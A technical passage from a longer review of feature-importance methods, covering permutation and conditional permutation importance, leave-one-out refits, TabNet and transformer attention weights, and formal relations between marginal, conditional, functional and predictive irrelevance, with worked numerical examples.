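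Permutation importance also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose that shuffling a feature lowers the predicted risk of a patient who died from 0.9 to 0.6. If the loss is the share of wrong classifications, with a cut-off at 0.5, it doesn't change. The log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When the outcome is rare, a model may classify every patient as a survivor both before and after the shuffle. All its features then score zero for accuracy, even if its risk estimates are useful. According to the SAS software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman first used misclassification but later rejected it as too volatile when there are many features. The replacement was the margin, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class.

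Permutation importance can be computed on the training data or on new data. If a model has memorised noise in a useless feature, shuffling that feature worsens the model's predictions on the training data, so the feature gets a positive score. On new data the memorised noise does not help, and the expected score of a useless, independent feature is about zero. In a random forest, the random draw for each tree leaves out roughly a third of the data, and these out-of-bag cases can be used as new data to test that tree.

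The score from a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with several random seeds. Averaging over many shuffles removes only this source of chance. To see how much the scores would change with other training data, the analyst has to refit the model on resampled data. *xplainfi* warns users if they compute confidence intervals from fewer than 10 such refits.

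Even with held-out data and repeated shuffles, permutation scores are more reliable for some types of feature than for others. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the scores of useless features averaged about zero but varied more from dataset to dataset for features with many categories, so the informative two-category feature did not always score highest. When the outcome's probability was 0.45 in one category and 0.55 in the other, that feature ranked first in only 19% of the datasets, about the same as if one of the five features had been picked at random. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, it ranked first in 93%. For conditional inference forests grown on random subsets drawn without replacement, the corresponding figures were 37% and 99%.

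### Shuffling creates impossible cases

Shuffling a feature breaks its links with the other features as well as with the outcome, which can create impossible records. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes telescope data in which one standard feature is calculated from three others. Shuffling any of the four therefore produces inconsistent records.

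The model has to extrapolate to such cases because its training data contains nothing like them. In the wage model, a 20-year-old with 12 years of schooling has about 2 years of experience. If the shuffle gives this person 40 years, the extra 38 years multiply the predicted wage by about 21 (38 × 0.035 = 1.33, and 10^1.33 ≈ 21). The permutation score for experience includes errors of this kind.

Ewald and colleagues construct an extreme case in which one feature is an exact copy of another, neither is related to the outcome, and the model predicts the first minus the second. The prediction is therefore zero for every real case. Shuffling the first feature makes the two differ and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so a useless feature gets a permutation importance of 2.

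Hooker and Mentch tested how this affects rankings by simulating an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the ninth had 1.2, and all ten varied equally. When the features were independent, linear regression, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other three features with the same weight, and often above the ninth, while linear regression kept the correct order.

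A smaller example shows why shuffling can make an irrelevant feature look important in a forest. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but closely correlated with x₁. The training cases have either low values of both or high values of both. Shuffling x₂ produces cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, a combination absent from the training data. A tree's prediction for such a case is the average outcome of the training cases that share its end point, and these may have low or high values of x₁, depending on where the tree split. In many trees the prediction changes a lot, so x₂ looks important. Neural networks fail differently, because networks trained on the same kind of data give widely varying predictions in regions with no training data.

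Shuffling related features can distort the scores of all but the simplest linear models. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear model that included products of pairs of features to house values in Boston. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than if it had guessed the average value for every house. When the shuffle preserved the relationships between features, the error rose by only 0.72, and the feature no longer ranked first. The scores of a random forest on the same data changed much less. A forest predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot predict house values outside their range, though its rankings can still be wrong. Because the same shuffle can distort two models' scores by very different amounts, permutation importance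 is less reliable for comparing models.

In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) describe a test for this problem in random forests. It measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases that determine its prediction, then compares that distance with the distance after shuffling an added column of random numbers. In simulated data with a few correlated features, the test flagged the strongly correlated features but not the independent ones. It loses power when there are many features, because distances between cases become nearly alike, so gene data with thousands of columns must first be condensed into a few groups.

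### Conditional shuffling

The first fix is to shuffle a feature only among cases with similar values for the other features. Pregnancy, for example, would be shuffled among women of similar age. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues proposed this in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008) after finding that ordinary shuffling favours correlated features. The formula for the score stays the same, but the replacement value now comes from the feature's distribution given all the other features.

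With many features, hardly any two cases are alike, so most methods need a second model that predicts the feature from the others. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes one approach, which adds to each prediction the prediction error from another, randomly drawn case. This can still give impossible values, such as a negative age. To keep values within the observed range, Borgonovo and colleagues use each feature's ranks to convert it to a bell-shaped scale, shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back. They prove that the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features jointly follow a normal distribution.

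Real data may not meet this condition, and the choice of method can change the scores a great deal. In the Boston data, a second method by Borgonovo and colleagues, which replaces each feature with an artificial counterpart called a knockoff, reduced the zoning feature's score from 220 to 54. The first method gave 0.72. Conditional scores depend on how well the second model describes the links between features, so studies that report them should name the method.

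### Leaving the feature out and refitting

The second repair is the leave-one-out refit, or LOCO:

importance = average loss of the model retrained without the feature − average loss of the full model

Refitting creates no artificial cases, but it requires an extra round of training for each feature. With 50 features and 10 repetitions to average out the randomness of training, that means 510 fits. Hooker and Mentch also consider a variant that keeps the column but shuffles it before retraining, so that both models have the same number of inputs. When they applied this variant to hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked low, although it had ranked high in a random forest's ordinary permutation scores, probably because other features carry much of the same information.

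Both repairs change the question. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ plus noise, and all three features have a variance of 1. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, and x₃ is independent of both. For a linear model with the correct coefficients, squared error and normally distributed features, results by Hooker and Mentch give these scores:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
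| Conditional shuffle | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out refit | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

x₁ and x₂ score far higher than the other features under the ordinary shuffle, but x₃ scores highest under the conditional shuffle and refitting. Those two methods count only the information in x₁ that x₂ doesn't already provide, which is 19% of its variance. The conditional scores are twice the refit scores because a shuffle replaces the lost information with a random draw, while a refitted model uses the best estimate from the remaining features. The doubling is specific to squared error and models of this kind, but it shows that scores from the two methods should not be plotted on the same axis.

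*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticises conditional shuffling for underestimating the importance of highly correlated features. This objection is fair if the goal is to find out which inputs affect the model's prediction. But a hospital that wants to know what it would lose by dropping one blood test needs the low score. Low scores for x₁ and x₂ do not justify dropping both, because removing both raises the squared error by 3.8, twenty times as much as removing one. Hooker and Mentch recommend measuring the effect of removing correlated features together as well as singly, because the joint effect cannot be calculated from the separate scores.

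Conditional shuffling tests one trained model, which may rely more on x₁ than on x₂ by chance. Refitting trains a new model without the feature and lets the other features take over, so it measures how well this kind of model can then perform. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's current model relies on postcode can't find out by training a different model without it.

### The statement each score supports

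Suppose that several tree models predict death in hospital, and creatinine, a blood test for kidney function, is one of the features. With invented figures, the scores would support these statements:

| Score | Statement |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | Splits on creatinine produced 12% of the total reduction in impurity on the forest's training data. |
| Total gain | Splits on creatinine produced 12% of the total reduction in training loss credited to the boosted model's splits. |
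| Split count | The boosted model's trees split on creatinine 340 times. |
| Permutation importance | On new patients, this model's log loss rises by 0.020 when creatinine values are shuffled among all patients. |
| Conditional permutation importance | On new patients, this model's log loss rises by 0.006 when each creatinine value is replaced by one drawn from patients with similar other measurements. |
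| Leave-one-out refit | On new patients, a model of the same kind trained without creatinine has a log loss 0.003 higher. |

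## What attention masks measure

When a neural network has an attention layer, many studies report that layer's weights as the network's importance scores. The network has no splits to add up, and it usually has too many coefficients to interpret one by one.

An attention layer computes a score for each input, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to add up the inputs. In the standard design, each score compares two lists of numbers, a key computed from the input and a query computed from the part of the network that receives the result. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the usual formula:

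output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, the keys and the values (the numbers that the layer adds up), and d is the number of entries in each key.

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 become weights of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and no weight is ever exactly zero. Sparsemax, an alternative, subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the weights sum to one. For the same scores, the amount is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The third input therefore gets 18% of the weight or none, depending on which function the designer picked.

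### How TabNet builds its list

Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, apply attention directly to the columns of a table. The network processes each case in several steps, usually between three and ten. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes a score for every feature, multiplies the score by a factor that depends on how much earlier steps used the feature, and applies sparsemax. The result is the mask for this step, and its weights sum to one.
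2. It multiplies the features by the mask and passes the products through several nonlinear layers.
3. It splits the result in two. One part goes towards the prediction, and the other helps to compute the next mask.

The factor in the first step is the product of (γ − mask weight) over all earlier steps, where γ is a setting. If age had a weight of 0.7 in the first mask, its factor for the second mask is 0.3 with γ = 1 and 0.8 with γ = 1.5. A low weight in a late mask may therefore only mean that an earlier step already used the feature, much as in boosting.

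To combine the masks, Arık and Pfister weight each step by the size of its output. They call this size η and calculate it by adding up the positive numbers in the part that goes towards the prediction. With M[i, j] for the weight of feature j in the mask of step i,

importance of feature j = Σᵢ η[i] × M[i, j] / Σₖ Σᵢ η[i] × M[i, k]

The denominator adds up the same products over all features k, so the scores for each case sum to one. The table shows the calculation for one patient, using invented masks.

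| | Step 1 (η = 1) | Step 2 (η = 3) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Creatinine | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | 0.8 | 0.600 |

Age has the largest weight in the first mask but the lowest combined score, because the first step's output is small. Adding up the masks without η would have ranked age second. Averaging the combined scores over all patients gives a global list of feature scores.

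The formula leaves out the network's last layer, which multiplies the steps' outputs by positive or negative coefficients to get the prediction. Suppose a step outputs two numbers, 5 and 5, and the last layer multiplies them by 1 and −1. The products cancel, so the step does not affect the prediction. Its η is still 10, and the features in its mask get a large share of the importance.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

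Suppose an attention layer gives a weight of 0.9 to an input with the value 1, and a weight of 0.1 to an input with the value 100. The first contributes 0.9 to the sum and the second contributes 10, so the input with the larger weight contributes less than a tenth as much.

Standardising the features makes such extreme cases rarer, but two problems remain. If standardising gives a feature an average of zero, a patient with the average value gets no contribution from it, whatever its weight. The next layer can also undo the mask. If the mask gives two features weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and 4, both end up with a coefficient of 0.8, so the output depends equally on both even though one has four times the mask weight of the other. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a partial remedy by Kobayashi and colleagues, which accounts for the size of what each weight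 multiplies.

Arık and Pfister note that a mask weight would correspond to importance if the processing within a step were linear, which it is not. They are more confident that a feature with a weight of zero at some step should contribute nothing to that step's output. This is true only of the feature's direct contribution, because TabNet computes its first mask from a summary of all the features, before any masking. A feature whose weight is zero at every step can still influence which other features the masks let through, so changing it may change the prediction.

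Mask weights have no sign, so a weight of 0.6 on blood pressure does not show whether high pressure raises or lowers the predicted risk. The direction could also differ between younger and older patients.

The weights in a mask sum to one by construction, even in a network trained on random outcomes. The average weight is about 0.07 with 14 features and 0.00005 with 20,000 genes. If an analyst adds a column and it receives some weight, the total weight on the other columns must fall, even if the predictions depend on them as much as before. A weight of 0.3 in one network is therefore not comparable with 0.3 in a network with different inputs.

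How concentrated the list is depends partly on settings. TabNet includes a penalty that favours masks with few nonzero weights, and the analyst chooses its strength. *InterpreTabNet* (2024), which describes a version modified to favour such masks more strongly, found that the original network's masks highlight several features for a given case. Even with only two steps, the two masks together used every feature. If one TabNet gives a short list and another gives a long one, the difference may come from the penalty rather than the data.

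### Attention in transformers for tables

Many newer networks for tables are transformers, which stack attention layers. In *TabOmics*, López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) trained one on artificial tables. It predicts outcomes for new cases from labelled examples without further training. The network represents each cell as its own list of numbers and adds a column of cells for the outcome. In each of 12 blocks, the cells first take in information from other cells in the same row, then from cells in the same column.

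A feature's importance score is the attention weight from the outcome cell to the feature's cell, averaged over all the test cases and all 72 attention heads. Each of the 12 blocks has six heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel.

After the first block, the cell for age already contains information from the other cells in its row, so a weight on that cell in the last block applies to a mixture of features. Information about kidney function could reach the outcome cell through the age cell, and its importance would then be attributed to age. TabNet avoids this problem at the input because its masks multiply the original features, but its later layers mix the features too.

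The list also depends on which layer the analyst reads. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) examined TabPFN, a well-known transformer for tables, on data with two informative features and some random ones. The network predicted well, with an AUC of 0.974. In layer 3, attention was mostly on the outcome cell. In the middle layers it spread across the features and then began to concentrate, and by layer 12, the last, it was on the two informative features. An analyst who read layer 3 instead of layer 12 would have got the wrong list.

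*TabPFN-Wide* (2025) averages attention over all cases, heads and layers, while acknowledging that it can vary substantially across them. The paper argues that a feature with high weights in many places is probably important. But a plain average counts every head equally, even though heads differ greatly in how much they matter. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment in which Michel and colleagues switched off the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time. Switching off any one head usually made little difference, and the heads with the highest average attention were not necessarily the most important.

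### The dispute of 2019

In 2019, language researchers argued about attention, mainly in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. Their arguments also apply to tabular data.

Jain and Wallace started the debate over whether attention explains predictions with *Attention is not Explanation*, which reported two experiments. In the first, they compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as gradients, which show how much the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), the two were not necessarily strongly correlated. In the second, they searched for very different attention weights that would leave a trained network's prediction almost unchanged, and often found them.

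Different attention weights can produce the same output. If three inputs have the values 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the second gives 2, and so does putting half on the first and half on the third. The two sets of weights fall on entirely different inputs, but the rest of the network receives the same value from both.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith removed words from the input and observed how quickly the network's decision flipped, as described in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). If a ranking of the words is good, removing the top few should flip the decision. Ranking words by attention multiplied by its gradient worked better than ranking them by attention alone. This fits the earlier examples, since the gradient reflects what the rest of the network does with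 a weight.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as a free-standing number, detached from the parameters that compute it. In a trained network, the same parameters produce the weights for every text, so the network can't simply adopt new weights for one text. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes their point by saying that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

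The reply reasonably defends using attention weights to study one particular network, but it is less helpful for comparing lists from several models. If networks with nearly the same predictions can have very different weights, a difference between two lists may not reflect any difference in the models' predictions or anything in the data. The low correlation with gradients is weaker evidence against attention than it may seem, because gradients measure only the effect of small changes and are not a definitive measure of importance either.

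The dispute led to a lasting distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) used a dataset in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. Words about animals and the outdoors are more common in this dataset when the answer is yes. If a network relies on this correlation, a faithful attention map will highlight those words, and a person who doesn't know about the correlation will find the map implausible.

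Nguyen and colleagues then measured plausibility. Human annotators had marked the words that justify each answer, and a simple rule marked words with close counterparts in the other sentence. Across most settings of the rule's cut-off, the human marks matched the rule with an AUC of about 0.63 to 0.65, and the network's attention with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Raw attention was only loosely related to the words people would mark. Similarly, when doctors in a medical study recognise the top features of an attention list, this shows that the list is plausible, not that the model relies on those features.

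### Tests that intervene on the model

Kadem and Zheng describe a shift since then from looking at attention to intervening on it, by switching off part of the network and measuring how much worse the network performs. If attention is faithful, removing the parts with the most attention weight should reduce performance the most.

Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, ran this test on a fake-voice detector. The detector takes the outputs of 13 layers of a large speech network and combines them by attention, with queries computed from hand-designed measurements such as irregularities in pitch. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path, recorded how much the error rate rose, and correlated the rise with the layer's attention weight. The test covered two kinds of fraud: genuine recordings played back through a loudspeaker and computer-generated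 speech.

For replayed recordings, the rank correlation was +0.62 (p = 0.03), so layers with more attention tended to matter more. For computer-generated speech it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which gives no reason to think that attention tracked importance. Won also switched off the entire attention branch. The error rate for replayed recordings rose from 2.00% to 2.76%, but for generated speech it fell from 2.19% to 1.52%, so the detector handled generated speech better without the branch that produced the weights.

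The attention map was still very stable. When Won recomputed it on 200 random resamplings of the recordings, the average rank correlation between maps was 0.993, and the largest weight was always in the same place. Attention weights control how information enters a mixture, and they can do so very consistently even if the rest of the network doesn't use the result. The resamplings all used a single trained detector, so they don't show whether a second round of training would produce the same map.

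The study is limited because its weights are on layers of a speech network, not on features in a table, and because each correlation rests on only 13 points, which makes p = 0.03 fairly weak evidence. Removal tests also share the weaknesses of refitting and shuffling. Kadem and Zheng point out that two parts that do the same job can both look unimportant, and that setting a part to zero can create internal states that never occur in normal use. Replacing the part with its average value makes such states less likely.

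Raieli and colleagues ran a comparable test on artificial tabular data, removing features in order of their network's attention weights. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed a feature with a high weight, and starting with the lowest-weighted features identified the uninformative ones. They concluded that attention weights can serve as importance scores. The test supports using the weights to tell useful features from noise, but it is less informative about the order of the useful ones.

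### Known answers and repeated training

Arık and Pfister tested TabNet's masks on artificial data in which they knew which features mattered. In one dataset, the outcome depended on features 3 to 6, and the combined masks were almost zero for all the others. In another, feature 11 determined whether the outcome depended on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. The masks picked out feature 11 and gave almost no weight to features outside the two groups. A single global ranking could not have shown this success. But the published masks come from networks trained on 10 million cases, because these gave a sharper selection than the 10,000 used for the accuracy tests. Few medical studies have nearly that much data.

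Arık and Pfister's tests on real data are less conclusive. On a dataset of mushrooms, TabNet gave odour 43% of the importance in predicting edibility, while other methods gave it less than 30%. Arık and Pfister expected a high score because odour alone allows more than 98.5% accuracy. But that accuracy measures how well odour predicts edibility on its own, and does not imply any particular share of the mask weight. On the Adult Census Income data, they found TabNet's ranking consistent with well-known methods. The published ranks of 12 features give it a rank correlation of 0.64 with SHAP and 0.71 with XGBoost. But SHAP and XGBoost correlate at only 0.48 with each other, so agreement with them is a weak test.

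More worryingly, a network's feature ranking can change when it is retrained on the same data. In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) created data with ten features, of which three mattered. The sixth feature determined the outcome in 45% of cases, the first in 35% and the second in 20%, so the expected order was sixth, first, second. They trained TabNet ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. Test accuracy was at least 0.996 in every run, but the top three features were wrong in six of them.

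Three of the six errors are less serious than the others. Two of these runs swapped the sixth and first features, and the third put the second feature ahead of the sixth. In the 80% of cases that depend on the sixth and first features, either one is enough to predict the outcome, so networks may rely on them to different degrees and still predict equally well. A mask that ranks the first feature highest may therefore correctly describe its own network. In the other three runs, a feature with no connection to the outcome took third place. An analyst who had trained the network only once could not have detected this from its accuracy.

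Permutation importance gave the expected order for both a random forest and gradient boosting. Uçar and Hajiramezanali's own method, which trains several small mask networks with different seeds and averages their parameters, also gave the expected order in all ten runs. They had an interest in their method doing well, but others can easily repeat the TabNet results.

In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied tasks where the output depends on only a small segment of the input. They also found that ordinary training sometimes produced accurate networks whose attention could not be interpreted as pointing to that segment. Training methods that encourage sparse attention improved interpretability.

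López-García and colleagues tested transformers' attention scores on generated tables with 50 labelled training cases and 200 to 30,000 features, of which three, five or seven were informative. The chance that an informative feature scored higher than an uninformative one was between 0.83 and 0.86 at every table width. With a random forest's impurity importance, that chance fell from 0.73 at 200 features to 0.53 at 30,000. Even with attention scores, an average of more than 4,000 uninformative features ranked above each informative one in the 30,000-feature tables. The tables also contained no redundant copies of informative features, which cause much of the difficulty in real data.

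In the same experiment, TabPFN-Wide's attention identified the informative features in tables with 30,000 features about as well as TabOmics did, but the model's predictions had an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing. A network's attention can therefore identify informative features even when the network's predictions make no effective use of them.

López-García and colleagues compared the top 100 genes from different training subsets of real gene data. Two lists from TabOmics shared about half of their genes, compared with about a quarter for random forests and three quarters for a simple test of one gene at a time. For breast cancer subtypes, the top ten genes from TabOmics included on average between four and five of the 50 genes that define the subtypes, when far fewer than one would be expected by chance. López-García and colleagues treat this as a check that the method works, not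 a biological discovery, because the subtype labels come from those 50 genes.

### The statement a mask supports

Suppose a TabNet model predicts death in hospital from the same records as the tree models, and its global list gives creatinine a score of 0.12. This means that creatinine received 12% of the mask weight in this trained network, averaged over these patients, with each step weighted by the size of its output.

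## When different measures must agree and when they cannot

Creatinine could have 12% of the mask weight in an attention network and 12% of the impurity reduction in a random forest, but the match would be a coincidence because the two scores measure different things. Scores of zero are more useful to compare. On any scale, zero suggests that the feature doesn't matter, in a sense that depends on the measure. Raskutti and colleagues build their framework by defining each kind of irrelevance as an exact statement, then working out when two of the statements hold for the same features.

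Let Xⱼ be the feature, X₋ⱼ all the other features and Y the outcome. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". Apart from causal irrelevance, which coincides with the marginal kind when an experimenter randomises the feature, the kinds are:

- **Marginal:** Y ⊥ Xⱼ. The feature alone carries no information about the outcome.
- **Conditional:** Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ. The feature adds no information to the others.
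- **Functional:** f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every x. Some formula g without the feature always gives the same prediction as f.
- **Predictive:** R*₋ⱼ = R*. Here R* is the lowest expected loss that a class of models can reach with all the features, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest it can reach without Xⱼ.

A score of zero does not always prove the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect. Correlation screening, for example, is meant to detect marginal irrelevance, but if X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X determines Y completely.

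### Functional and conditional relevance

Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is functionally irrelevant exactly when it is conditionally irrelevant if four conditions hold:

1. The features determine the outcome without any noise, so Y = f(X).
2. f changes smoothly enough with xⱼ, without jumps.
3. Whatever values the other features have, Xⱼ can still vary over a continuous range.
4. The other features never determine Xⱼ.

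This holds because, if f does not use xⱼ, the other features determine the outcome and Xⱼ adds nothing to them. Conversely, if Xⱼ adds nothing to the other features, the outcome stays the same as xⱼ varies over its range, so f does not depend on xⱼ in that range.

The first condition is stricter than necessary. It would exclude nearly all medical data, since two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove the same equivalence for two common kinds of noisy data, assuming no feature is an exact function of the others. In one, the outcome is m(X) plus noise independent of the features. In the other, the outcome is yes or no and its probability is σ(m(X)), where σ is a one-to-one curve such as the logistic function. Any risk strictly between 0 and 1 has this form, so the result applies to the risk models that medical studies fit.

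The condition on the noise matters for numerical outcomes. Suppose patients stay five days on average in both wards of a hospital, but the length of stay varies far more in one. A formula for the average stay doesn't need the ward, so the ward is functionally irrelevant. But it is still conditionally relevant, because it helps predict the chance of a three-week stay.

Duplicated columns break the equivalence in the other direction. Let X₂ be a copy of X₁, both with a variance of 1, and let Y = X₁. Each column is conditionally irrelevant because it adds nothing to the other. But the formulas x₂, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ all predict Y perfectly, and shuffling the first column raises their squared errors by 0, 0.5 and 200 respectively. The column's refit score is zero in all three cases because a model refitted without it can use the copy.

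Near copies have a milder form of the same problem. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) uses the total Sobol' index, which under squared error is the refit score divided by the variance of the outcome. In its example, two features each have an index of 0.5, and both indices fall to 0 when the features become perfectly correlated. If the outcome is the sum of two equally variable features with correlation ρ, each index is (1 − ρ)/2, which falls to 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9 even though the formula x₁ + x₂ has not changed.

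These results all concern the true relationship between features and outcome, but a fitted model may depend on features that the true relationship does not involve. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to filter out most conditionally irrelevant features, and their experiments support this, but it is not guaranteed. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a trained linear model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, although neither feature was related to the outcome. The two features were nearly identical, so the term almost cancelled out and did not harm the predictions.

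### Predictive and conditional relevance

The refit score measures predictive relevance. Raskutti and colleagues show that it is zero exactly when the feature is conditionally irrelevant, under these conditions:

1. The class of models is rich enough to contain the true probabilities of the outcome given the features.
2. The loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss.
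3. If leaving out the feature does not raise the lowest possible loss, the class also contains a best model that does not use the feature.

Unlike log loss, the share of wrong classifications is not strictly proper. Suppose that the risk of death is 0.2 for half of the patients and 0.4 for the rest, and that a single blood test tells the two groups apart. With or without the test, the best classification is "survives" for everyone, which is wrong for 30% of patients, so the test's refit score is zero. Under log loss, leaving out the test raises the expected loss from 0.587 to 0.611, so its score is 0.024. Two studies with the same data and models could therefore disagree about whether the test is useful because they chose different losses.

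Squared error would also work here, because the average of a zero-or-one outcome is its probability. For a numerical outcome, squared error reflects only changes in the average. In the hospital with two wards, the ward's refit score under squared error is zero.

An overly simple class of models can fail in the opposite way. Raskutti and colleagues let X₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, with X₂ = X₁² and Y = X₂. X₁ determines X₂, so X₂ is conditionally irrelevant. A linear model with both features predicts perfectly by using x₂. Without x₂, the best straight line in x₁ is flat, at 1/3, with a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.089. A flexible model such as a large forest can learn the curve from x₁ alone, so it loses almost no accuracy without x₂. The refit score of X₂ is therefore clearly positive for the linear model and close to zero for the forest, and both scores correctly describe how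 much each kind of model needs X₂.

### Marginal and conditional relevance

If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The reverse is false, and the standard counterexample is exclusive or (XOR), the rule in the socks example. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Y is 1 with probability ½ whatever X₁ is, so X₁ is marginally irrelevant. But X₁ is conditionally relevant, because it determines Y once X₂ is known.

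The measures therefore disagree. Each feature's correlation with Y is zero, and so are both coefficients in a linear model. A model that has learned the rule makes no mistakes, but shuffling one feature makes it wrong half of the time. Its log loss then becomes infinite, because it assigns zero probability to outcomes that occur. The refit score under log loss is 0.69, which is the loss from predicting a probability of ½ every time. In a tree, the first split does not reduce impurity and the second provides all of the reduction, so all of the importance goes to whichever feature the tree uses second.

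When features are correlated, even the one-way implication fails. If Y = X₁ and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, then X₂ predicts Y well on its own but adds nothing once X₁ is known.

### What zero and non-zero scores imply

Ewald and colleagues worked out which conclusions about the data follow from three of the scores. In the table, "best possible" means no other model has a lower expected loss.

| Score | Value | Assumptions | Conclusion |
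|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Not zero | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the others | Marginal association |
| Permutation | Zero | Best possible model under log loss; the feature is independent of the others, both overall and among cases with the same outcome | No marginal association |
| Conditional permutation | Not zero | None | Conditional association |
| Conditional permutation | Zero | Best possible model under log loss | No conditional association |
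| Leave-one-out refit | Not zero | Best possible models under squared error or log loss | Conditional association |
| Leave-one-out refit | Zero | Best possible models under log loss | No conditional association |

A non-zero conditional permutation score means that the feature is associated with the outcome given the other features, even if the model is bad. If the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the others, replacing it with a draw from its distribution given the others leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged, so the expected loss stays the same. This holds for exact expected losses and exact draws. An analyst can only estimate both, and an estimated score is almost never exactly zero, even when the feature adds nothing.

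Ordinary permutation does need an assumption, as the earlier example of two identical, useless features and the model x₁ − x₂ shows. If all variances equal 1, shuffling x₁ raises the squared error from 1 to the variance of Y − x̃₁ + x₂, which is 3, so x₁ scores 2 despite having no association with the outcome. Requiring the features to be independent would exclude this example but not XOR, where independent features have positive permutation scores although neither is associated with the outcome on its own. The assumption must therefore be about independence among cases with the same outcome, which XOR violates because, among pairs of coins that match, one coin determines the other.

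For a yes-or-no outcome, the row for a permutation score of zero turns out to be almost empty. Let p be the share of cases with the outcome. If the feature is independent of the others within each outcome group, then for any value of the feature and any values of the others,

P(both) − P(feature) × P(others) = p(1 − p) × D(feature) × D(others)

where D is the difference in probability between cases with and without the outcome. Independence overall makes the left side zero, so one of the differences must always be zero. If the other features do predict the outcome, the assumptions already imply that this feature does not, before anyone has computed its score.

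The rows for refit scores are more useful, but they apply only to the best possible models, and Ewald and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of having one. The linear model of the quadratic outcome shows what can go wrong without one.

Impurity importance and attention weights have no comparable guarantees. Two identical columns can both have positive impurity importance in a forest, even though each adds no information once the other is known. A feature with a TabNet mask of zero can still influence the prediction.

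### From coefficients to permutation importance

Agreement about which features score zero does not settle how the others rank. For that, the formulas behind the scores are needed, and the simplest one connects regression coefficients with permutation importance. Suppose a linear model gives feature x the coefficient β and leaves an error e on a case. Replacing x with the shuffled value x̃ changes the error to e + β(x − x̃). Its average square is

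average of e² + 2β × average of e(x − x̃) + β² × average of (x − x̃)²

In a least-squares fit, e is uncorrelated with x on the training data, and the shuffled value has no connection with e, so the middle term averages out to zero. The two values x and x̃ are like independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between such draws is twice the variance. Hence

permutation importance = 2β² × variance of x

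or twice the square of the standardised coefficient, as Hooker and Mentch found. Squaring does not change the order of positive numbers. A least-squares model therefore ranks its features identically by standardised coefficient and by permutation importance, however strongly the features are correlated.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives a formula for any linear model, whether or not least squares produced it. With two features, the permutation importance of x₁ under squared error is

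2β₁ × [covariance of Y and x₁ − β₂ × covariance of x₂ and x₁]

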